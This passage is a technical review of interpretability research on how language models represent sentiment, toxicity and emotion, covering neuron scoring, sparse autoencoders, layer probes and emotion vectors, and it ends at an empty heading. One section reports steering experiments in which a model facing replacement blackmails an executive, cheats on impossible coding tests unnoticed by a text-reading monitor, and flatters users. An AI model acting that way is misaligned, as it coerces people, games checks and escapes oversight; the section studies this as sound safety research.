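Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a classifier depends on the sentiment unit. Using the network OpenAI had released, they fitted three classifiers on each of four datasets: one with all the units, one with all but the sentiment unit, and one with only the sentiment unit.

| Dataset | All units | All but the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
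|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, the classifiers lost at most 0.7 points of accuracy. On SST, accuracy rose slightly, and Donnelly and Roegiest say the unit appears to hinder the classifier there. But the difference is about two sentences in their test set, so it is more likely noise.

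Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and fitted a classifier to each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on SST. This is good evidence against the claim that nearly all the information is in one unit, but it doesn't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary, because a classifier with 100 inputs can combine many weak signals. A fairer comparison is with other single units. When they tested each unit by itself, many were poor predictors, though some came close to the sentiment unit.

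A strongly predictive unit also appeared when they trained their own copy of the network from scratch, and again in a reproduction by Nvidia. In both copies the sign was the opposite of the original's, so high values meant negative sentiment. This architecture seems to develop such a unit regularly when trained on reviews.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Radford and colleagues showed that the unit is nearly sufficient for reading sentiment, at least in long reviews. In short texts, it scores about three points lower than the full set of units. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it isn't necessary, because the same information is available from the other units. Both findings can be true because the units carry redundant information. Neither shows whether the network itself could work without the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from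 the classifier's inputs, not from the network.

Their other experiment showed a weakness in reading the memory only at the end of a text, because much of what the final values measure is the sentiment of the last few words. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 92% to 52%. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and there one extra word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to between 50% and 53%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89% on SST whichever word they added, though its accuracy on the original sentences was a few points lower than that of the classifier using final values.

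### Scoring every neuron in a transformer

The sentiment unit was found more or less by accident, but researchers at Apple search for such units systematically by treating every neuron in a transformer as a classifier. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to toxicity in seven pretrained models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters.

The researchers took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset and recorded each neuron's highest value on any token of each comment, before the nonlinear function. They did this for every output of the linear layers outside the attention blocks, including the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. They then measured how well each neuron's 2,500 values separated toxic comments from the rest. They call a neuron an "expert" if it does this better than chance.

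An earlier version of the method measured expertise by average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that are flagged. The AP of a useless neuron equals the share of positive examples, which would be 0.2 here, so AP values from datasets with different class balances aren't comparable. Suau and colleagues switched to AUROC, which avoids this problem, and found that choosing neurons by either measure led to similar results.

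They then used the scores to make the models less toxic. Their rule, AurA, multiplies the output of every neuron whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by the factor

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC).

For a neuron with an AUROC of 0.85, the scaling factor α is 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3, so an activation of 4 becomes 1.2. At an AUROC of 0.6, α is 0.8. For a neuron that detects toxicity perfectly, α is 0, so its activation becomes zero. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by α has the same effect, so the change can be permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

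The rule has no setting to tune, and it tolerates errors in the scores. With 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.014. Half of these neurons will have an AUROC above 0.5 by chance, but most of their factors will be 0.97 or higher.

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues had each model continue each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. The score is the chance that an automatic classifier labels at least one of the 25 continuations toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 9 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones.

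| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity with AurA | Perplexity before | Perplexity with AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.382 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.63 |
| MPT 7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.32 |
| MPT 30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.96 |

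Toxicity fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Fluency usually declined only slightly, but Llama 2's perplexity rose by a third. Average scores on five question-answering and common-sense benchmarks changed by less than three points, but Falcon 7B's exact matches on one of them, TriviaQA, fell from 38% to 23%. Part of that drop came from wordier answers, such as a full sentence where the reference answer was only "Baltimore". Accepting such answers reduced the drop from 15.5 to about 9 points.

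The neurons that best decode toxicity also seem to help produce it, which decoding alone does not guarantee. When Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons in MPT 7B, perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed. Other researchers have found vectors in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks that promote toxic words, which is consistent with this.

Two features of the evaluation make the results look more clear-cut than they are. First, the classifier that scored the continuations was trained on Jigsaw's labels, which were also used to choose the neurons, so both depend on the same definition of toxicity. Human annotators did, however, find the continuations about half as toxic on average, which supports the main result. Second, the fluency test compared toxic Jigsaw comments, on which AurA raised the models' perplexity by a median of 193, with Wikipedia, on which perplexity barely changed.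 Wikipedia differs from Jigsaw's comments in much more than toxicity, so a model that had become worse at informal argument of any kind would produce the same pattern.

Switching the best neurons off is less reliable. In MPT 7B, setting every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero pushed perplexity above 1,000, and zeroing a tuned number of neurons reduced toxicity by a factor of only 1.1. Halving the output of the top neurons worked well for up to about 4,000 neurons. In Mistral, however, zeroing a tuned number of neurons beat AurA on both toxicity (0.103) and perplexity (6.78). Suau and colleagues suspect that Mistral's different feed-forward design is responsible.

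The lowest damping factors in these models lie between about 0.2 and 0.3, so the best toxicity neurons have AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9. That is far above chance but not good enough for a detector. Suppose a neuron has an AUROC of 0.9, its values for toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, and 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments. A threshold that catches 80% of the toxic comments would also flag about 17% of the harmless ones, and only about three in ten flagged comments would be toxic.

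### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A high score for toxicity doesn't mean that a neuron represents toxicity. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used the same method to find expert neurons for everyday concepts such as "dog" and "vehicle". When they repeated the search in GPT-2 with different samples of sentences, the sets of experts overlapped by about 80%, so the method was fairly stable.

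But different concepts shared many experts. In Pythia 12B, an open model, 42% of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". The figure was 76% for four sports and the concept "sport". Pairs of concepts that people judge to be more similar shared more experts, with a rank correlation of 0.79. A toxicity neuron could therefore easily be a neuron for anger, swearing or arguments about religion, and the 2,000 harmless comments would reveal this only if enough of them contained these things.

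Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes this property from superposition, its best-known explanation. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. This can work if each concept is rarely present. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when the directions are exactly at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

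Scores for single neurons can understate how well a small set of neurons separates the classes. Suppose that a text has a sentiment s and a formality f, each either 1 or −1, and that all four combinations are equally common. One neuron outputs s + f and another outputs s − f. The first neuron outputs 2 or 0 on positive texts and 0 or −2 on negative texts. Of the four possible pairs of a positive and a negative text's values, three are in the right order and one is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The second neuron has the same score, but the sum of the two outputs is 2s, which separates the classes perfectly.

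The best toxicity neurons reach an AUROC of about 0.875. Such a score can mean that the model represents a concept only roughly, or that it represents the concept precisely but not in any single neuron. Experiments on transformers have found a single direction for sentiment, and such a direction can involve any number of neurons.

### Sparse probing and the trouble with rankings

Sparse probing tests how well a concept can be decoded from one or a few units instead of a whole layer. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trace the method to Gurnee and others, who used it in 2023 to look for neurons that respond to particular contexts. The researcher ranks all units by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the top k, and trains a linear probe on only those. Repeating this for several values of k shows how concentrated the concept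 is in a few units. If accuracy is high at k = 1 and hardly rises as k grows, one unit is enough to decode the concept. If accuracy climbs steadily, either the concept is spread across many units or the ranking has missed the best ones.

The last possibility is a difficulty because any ranking that considers one unit at a time can miss units that help only in combination. In the example above, a unit that outputs only f has the same average for positive and negative texts, so it would come last. But a probe that already has the unit s + f could subtract f and recover the sentiment exactly. When several units carry the same information, however, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so a zero weight doesn't mean that a unit is uninformative on its own.

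Antverg and Belinkov described two further pitfalls in 2022. First, the accuracy of a probe on the top k units depends on both the ranking and the probe, so a good probe can make a poor ranking look good. Second, ranking units by how much information they carry may give a different order from ranking them by how much the model uses them. Donnelly and Roegiest's random sets illustrate the first pitfall, because most of them beat the best-known sentiment unit without any ranking. A high score at k = 100 is therefore weak evidence for a ranking unless it clearly exceeds the scores of random sets of 100 units.

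### Sparse autoencoder latents

If neurons mix concepts, a better set of units might separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to find such a set. It rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, and then rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training uses no labels and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), so the network has to rebuild the activations accurately while using few latents. Each latent adds its own direction, a column of W₂, to the rebuilt vector. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept, so that a single latent might represent insults or praise.

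Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and compared them on eight measures, including sparse probing with one latent. The SAEs that reconstructed the activations best weren't reliably the best at isolating concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of latents of increasing size, reconstructed the activations slightly less well but detected concepts best.

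SAE latents can be unreliable detectors because of a known flaw called feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents, so when it has a latent for a specific concept, it may stop using the more general latent in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that begin with S, which might activate on 95% of such words but unpredictably miss the other 5% because other latents represent them instead. Similarly, a latent for insults could fail to activate on a common slur that has its own latent, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the insult latent would not notice.

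### Latents compared with ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents are better inputs for a probe than the activations themselves. The 113 two-class tasks they collected include identifying hate speech and offensive language in tweets, toxic messages to chatbots, the sentiment of film reviews, five-star Amazon reviews, and tweets that express worry, happiness or sadness. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with SAEs of about 16,000 to a million latents.

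For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. To avoid selecting methods by their test scores, they chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved the test score.

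The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, so they also tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and deliberately wrong labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. Because these results are averages over all 113 tasks, latents could still help on a particular task, such as detecting hate speech.

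An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how such a result can arise. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text, with learned weights for the tokens, so much of the apparent benefit of latents had come from using more of the text.

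Single latents were also fragile. One detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Another distinguished human-written from machine-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because it responds to punctuation and the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop. An ordinary probe had learned the same shortcut. A latent that scores well at detecting toxicity needs the same scrutiny as any other probe.

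One result favours small sets of latents. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many labels appeared to be wrong, judging by the majority vote of three other language models. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression on the full activations. Over the whole dataset, however, the methods were about equally accurate. A probe with fewer inputs has less opportunity to learn the mistakes in its training labels. This could be useful for toxicity, where labels are often doubtful.

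### Do the same latents come back?

If latents were the model's own units, an SAE retrained from a different random start should find the same ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tested this in ten models and found that the latents that seem most important are often the least reproducible. The paper measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicts text when that latent is set to zero. In the five worst-affected models, 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

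The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values that transformers produce in a few entries of the residual stream, often at the first token of a text. They are so large that in the middle layers a single direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can rebuild this direction from one latent that points along it, or from dozens that point partly along it and cancel each other out in every other direction. Infinitely many such combinations are possible, and each training run produces a different one. Removing one of these latents disrupts the cancellation and makes the model's predictions worse, so the latent looks important even though it represents nothing in particular.

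The same direction inflates the usual measure of an SAE's quality. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside that direction. Delisle and Tan address this by removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards. With this change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models reappeared in other runs.

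This undermines claims that a latent matters to the model because removing it does damage. It has less bearing on latents chosen because they can tell two classes apart. When Delisle and Tan tested such latents on SST-2, Amazon reviews, news topics and emotions, removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one point. The problem is also unlikely to explain Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results on Gemma 2 9B, because that is one of the two models in which the most important latents did reappear.

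The table shows how accuracy in the same experiment grows with the number of latents, averaged over the four tasks, for SAEs trained in the standard way.

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 59.7% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
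| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Twenty latents chosen at random reached only 46% to 48% in these models, so the ranking contributes a lot here. The first column understates how well single latents classify sentiment, because the news and emotion tasks have more than two classes, which are hard to separate with one latent. On SST-2 alone, 20 latents classified 81% of examples correctly in GPT-2 and 91% in Gemma 2 9B.

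### When one unit is enough

How concentrated a concept is depends partly on the model's training data. The 2017 network was trained only on product reviews, in which sentiment affects almost every sentence. A unit devoted to sentiment would be less useful to a model trained on the whole web. The concept matters too. Sentiment polarity is roughly a single scale from bad to good, while the label "toxic" covers threats, obscenities, slurs and politely worded contempt, which share little vocabulary. A model could detect each of these with different neurons, none of which would score very high for toxicity as a whole. That would fit the AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9 and the thousands of neurons that Suau and colleagues had to damp. But the studies of sentiment and toxicity used different models, texts and scores, so they can't establish that toxicity is more spread out than sentiment.

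The number of units that matter also depends on the researcher's purpose. To read the sentiment of a long review, a researcher may need only one good unit, even if a hundred others carry the same information. To remove a concept, the researcher has to deal with every unit that carries it, since any that remain can make up for those removed. A researcher can check whether other units carry the concept by deleting the best unit and fitting a new probe to the rest, as Donnelly and Roegiest did. If accuracy barely falls, as with the sentiment unit, the concept is easy to read from one unit but also spread over many.

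## Probes for sentiment and emotion across a model's layers

Fitting a probe to every layer shows roughly where in a model a property becomes easy to decode. Di Palma and colleagues did this for sentiment in three Llama models and found that the best layer depended heavily on how the probe pooled the tokens of a text.

### Sentiment polarity in three Llama models

The study used film reviews from SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, and a set of tweets called Emotion, labelled as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. The training sets had between 6,000 and 8,530 texts. The researchers combined their six pooling methods with twelve kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They also asked the models for the label directly, using three prompts, including a zero-shot prompt with no solved examples.

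The table gives the best accuracy for each approach, with the layer in brackets. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 0 is the output of the first of the 8B model's 32 layers.

| Model | Dataset | Best probe | Best last-token probe | Zero-shot prompt | Best of three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SST-2 | 94.5% (10) | 93.5% (8) | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| 1B | Emotion | 78.8% (1 and 10) | 68.3% (7) | 21.4% | 34.8% |
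| 3B | SST-2 | 95.9% (5) | 95.2% (13) | 77.6% | 91.5% |
| 3B | Emotion | 82.2% (1) | 69.4% (4) | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| 8B | SST-2 | 96.05% (3) | 95.3% (14) | 93.41% | 93.41% |
| 8B | IMDB | 95.8% (4) | 92.7% (11) | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 8B | Rotten Tomatoes | 92.0% (9 and 14) | 91.8% (14) | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 8B | Emotion | 86.85% (0) | 68.85% (4) | 44.6% | 56.1% |

The last-token probes decoded polarity best near the middle of the 8B model, and Di Palma and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent polarity best. But probes that used other pooling methods decoded it much earlier. A logistic regression on the concatenated mean, maximum and minimum values had its top SST-2 score at layer 3, effectively tied with layer 14, where it got one more of the 1,821 sentences wrong.

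A likely explanation is that the two kinds of probe depend on different steps of the computation. The vector at "superb" may show that the word is positive after only a few layers, and pooling over all the tokens picks this up wherever the word appears. The last token's vector can reflect "superb" only after attention has moved that information to the end of the text. If so, the peak in the middle layers shows where the model has gathered sentiment at the last position, though sentiment is readable from other tokens in much earlier layers.

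The top scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers ranked the combinations of layer, classifier and pooling method by test accuracy, and the 8B model had up to 2,304 of them. With 1,821 test sentences, an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about half a point. Picking the highest score by chance could explain part of the probe's 2.6-point lead over the zero-shot prompt on the 8B model, but very little of the 22-point lead on the 1B model.

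### What it means when a probe beats the model's own answer

The probe learned from 6,920 labelled sentences and the zero-shot prompt contained none, so these gaps may not mean that the model fails to use sentiment information in its activations when it answers. A probe trained on labels learns about the dataset as well as about sentiment, such as whether a lukewarm review tends to count as positive. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa V3 Large, which was also fine-tuned on labels. It is about a twentieth the size of the 8B Llama and scored 95.99% on SST-2, classifying one fewer sentence correctly than the probe.

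The prompts were also a weak baseline. The few-shot prompt for polarity gave only two solved examples. Chain-of-thought prompts normally have a model write out its reasoning before answering, but this one told the model to reason privately and print only a number. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the 1B model scored almost exactly 50% on all three polarity datasets, as a model that always gave the same answer would. The same prompt raised the 3B model's accuracy on SST-2 from 77.6% to 91.5%. Some of the gap therefore reflects how well a small model follows a particular instruction.

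Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, report a result that helps to separate unused information from a simpler problem. They worked with two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and computed a margin for each text:

M = log p(positive) − log p(negative),

where p is the probability that the model gives that word as its answer. The model's own label is "positive" when M is above zero. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with M as its only input. This classifier sees nothing of the hidden layers, so all it can usefully do is move the threshold. On 5,000 SST-2 examples, it raised the 3B model's accuracy from 80.96% to 91.34%. The model had ranked the texts well, but zero was the wrong place to divide them.

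On tweets, by contrast, refitting the threshold for the 0.5B model left accuracy at 85.88%, while adding eight scores computed from one layer's activations raised it to 92.14%. Here the activations contained usable information that was missing from the model's answer.

Prompting baselines are also unstable. Across four wordings of the question, the 3B model's accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 79% to 88%. With the wording and scoring fixed, it was 91% on one sample of 600 SST-2 texts and 82% on another. A probe that beats a single prompt by ten points is therefore weak evidence that the model has information it doesn't use in its answers, unless the experimenters also refitted the threshold and varied the question.

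### Why one layer is enough for emotion

The best result on the Emotion dataset came from layer 0 of the 8B model, where a linear support vector machine, a classifier similar to logistic regression, labelled 86.85% of the tweets correctly. Little information has moved between positions after one layer, so each vector probably still reflects mainly its own token. The pooled vector again combined the mean, maximum and minimum of each activation across the tweet's tokens, so it roughly records which words the tweet contains.

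A classifier built from decision trees did nearly as well, at 86.55%, using only the largest values. Each split in such a tree tests whether an activation exceeded some threshold anywhere in the text, and a single strongly emotional word can push it over. The last-token probe can't test the whole tweet this way, and it reached only 68.85%. These results suggest that the successful probes detect words like "terrified" and "furious". Training the same classifiers on word counts would test this directly.

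A probe that reacts to emotion words regardless of context can misread a tweet. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) quotes one from the same dataset whose writer waited in a long line and "didnt feel impatient", which such a probe would classify as impatient. High accuracy on the whole dataset suggests only that such tweets are uncommon in it.

Emotion appeared at earlier layers than polarity largely because the emotion probe pooled all the tokens, while the polarity probe used only the last. With the same pooling, the best polarity probes on SST-2 and IMDB were at layers 3 and 4, only slightly later than the best emotion probe. The result therefore doesn't show that the model processes emotion before polarity.

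The gap between probing and prompting is widest for emotion, at 42 points on the 8B model with the zero-shot prompt. The boundary between "joy" and "love" is partly a convention of the dataset. A probe can learn that convention from 6,000 examples, but a model given only the six label names can't infer it.

### Looking for emotion directions that work across datasets

Reichman and colleagues looked for emotion directions that don't depend on one dataset's vocabulary. They started with a synthetic collection of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion was the main systematic difference between the texts. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

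In Llama 3.1 8B, the leading direction had anger and fear at one end and happiness and excitement at the other. This direction resembles what psychologists call valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The order of the emotions along it was similar from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

The researchers then examined eight datasets of human writing in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, including tweets, headlines and old German plays. On average, each emotion's direction in these texts was close to its direction in the synthetic ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

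Decoding individual texts was much harder. Probes restricted to the synthetic emotion space had average accuracies between 39% and 47%, depending on the model and on whether the text was in English. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained as an assistant, yielded 35% accuracy on a dataset of tweets. Di Palma and colleagues had decoded emotion from the same dataset with 87% accuracy. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the lower accuracy is what one would expect if the earlier probe relied heavily on features specific to those tweets.

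Reichman and colleagues also scored single neurons with the method Suau and colleagues used for toxicity. On average, 75% of the neurons in a layer had an AUROC above 0.9 for telling one emotion from the rest. That is surprisingly high compared with the toxicity neurons and hard to reconcile with probe accuracies below 50%. Perhaps the texts used to score the neurons were unusually easy to tell apart.

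Finally, the researchers trained a small network to shift the activations within the emotion space so that the model would name a chosen emotion when asked about the text. For English texts, this raised the share of such answers from 9% to 83% in Llama 3.1 8B. But the training rewarded exactly that answer, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on directions in this space.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

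The most detailed study so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in all, and told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Then they ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e is

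v(e) = m(e) − m,

where m(e) is the average over the stories about e and m is the average over all emotions. This is the difference of means again, with the other emotions in place of a neutral class.

To remove variation unrelated to emotion, the researchers ran neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation and subtracted each emotion vector's components along them.

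Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the 171 vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in a psychological study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal, or intensity, at 0.66. They don't find this structure surprising and expect simple word embeddings to have a similar one.

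Their tests of context are better evidence that the vectors track more than vocabulary. In one test, a user says they took Tylenol, the pain is gone, and they want help getting more. Two versions of the message differ by a single digit, which changes the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The early layers showed no systematic difference between the versions, but in the late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. Another test used negation. In the early layers, an emotion word activated its vector whether the user was "feeling" or "not feeling" that emotion, but by the late layers, activation for the negated version had dropped almost to zero. A probe on an early layer can therefore do well on texts that name the emotion they express and still fail on "not afraid".

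The researchers also tried to build a probe for a speaker's lasting emotional state, including emotions the speaker hides. They trained a classifier on artificial dialogues to choose among 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages that activated the probe most in a large collection of natural documents had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that, despite its held-out accuracy, the probe may have overfitted to quirks of the artificial dialogues.

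### How emotion vectors affect behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model by adding the vectors to its activations. In one test, the model plays an AI assistant that learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72%. Adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. These runs used an early version of the model, because the released version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

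In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of impossible tests. It cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they added it. In one example they examined closely, the steered model cheated but its writing showed no visible sign of desperation, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed it.

Sentiment polarity alone doesn't explain these effects. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, although they have opposite valence. Adding the vectors for the positive emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to flatter users or go along with their false beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

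### Replications in open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers repeated the extraction on open ones. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For each model, they used one set of stories written by Apertus and one by Gemma, with only nine stories per emotion. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) studied the base version of Gemma 2 27B and followed Anthropic's design closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how well the first two components matched human ratings.

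| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The first two rows give correlations from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the last four give the highest correlation at any layer, which inflates those figures somewhat. The human ratings also came from different sources. Even so, valence appears in every model.

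The evidence for arousal is weaker. In both of the smaller models, arousal was much clearer with Gemma's stories than with Apertus's, so the result depends on which model wrote the stories. Hollowell matched Anthropic's figure almost exactly but doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate axis only when all 171 emotions were included, and only in the later layers.

The correlation with valence also changed with depth differently across models. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked before the middle and, with Apertus's stories, was close to zero by layer 18. The later layers may still have encoded valence, because the first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which needn't be the direction that best predicts valence. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall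 arrangement of the emotion vectors barely changed in the layers where the correlation collapsed. A probe trained on valence ratings might have found valence there.

As a baseline relevant to the early decoding of emotion in Llama, Hollowell used the same stories to build emotion vectors from Gemma's token embeddings alone, before any layer had run. Their first component correlated with valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the main layer. The stories never name their emotion, but words for tears or a pounding heart apparently provide enough information to produce this correlation. For arousal, the correlation was 0.18 at the embeddings and 0.67 at the main layer, so the layers contribute much more to decoding arousal than valence.

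Hollowell also tested the emotion vectors on natural text, searching 47,274 documents for the token that activated each vector most strongly. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, and the passages around the emotion vectors' peaks usually matched the emotion. The vectors can therefore pick out emotional passages, but the token with the strongest activation is a poor guide to where the emotion lies. They also separate similar emotions poorly, since sixteen vectors for kinds of fear mostly peaked on the same few dozen passages, many about physical symptoms such as a racing heart.

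Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect the models' behaviour.

### Testing emotion vectors on sentiment data

If emotion vectors encode valence, they should help classify sentiment in texts that weren't used to create them. Khan and colleagues extracted eight vectors, four for positive emotions and four for negative, from Reddit comments labeled by emotion. They chose the layer that best separated emotions, without using sentiment labels. Then they represented each new text only by its projections onto the eight vectors and trained a logistic regression on these projections. The table compares its accuracy with that of probes on random directions and on the full layer.

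| Input to the probe | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotion scores | 81.9% | 79.1% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Random directions | 63.1% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| Full layer | 89.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% |

Eight numbers retained nearly all the sentiment information that a linear probe could extract from the layer on tweets, but they lost much more on film reviews, perhaps because critics judge films without expressing joy or fear.

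The emotion vectors also overlap geometrically with sentiment. Khan and colleagues computed a sentiment direction as a difference of means and found that 41% to 67% of its squared length lay in the span of the emotion vectors, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same dimension.

This overlap makes their removal experiment harder to interpret. Deleting the emotion space from the activations reduced the models' own accuracy on tweets by more than nine points, but it also changed the activations far more than deleting a random space did. When the researchers scaled the two changes to the same size, deleting the emotion space reduced accuracy by 2.4 points more than deleting the random space in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On SST-2 the difference was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even the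 effect on tweets may come from the sentiment direction that the emotion space partly contains, so the researchers don't claim to have found a mechanism specific to emotion.

### Representing an emotion and feeling it

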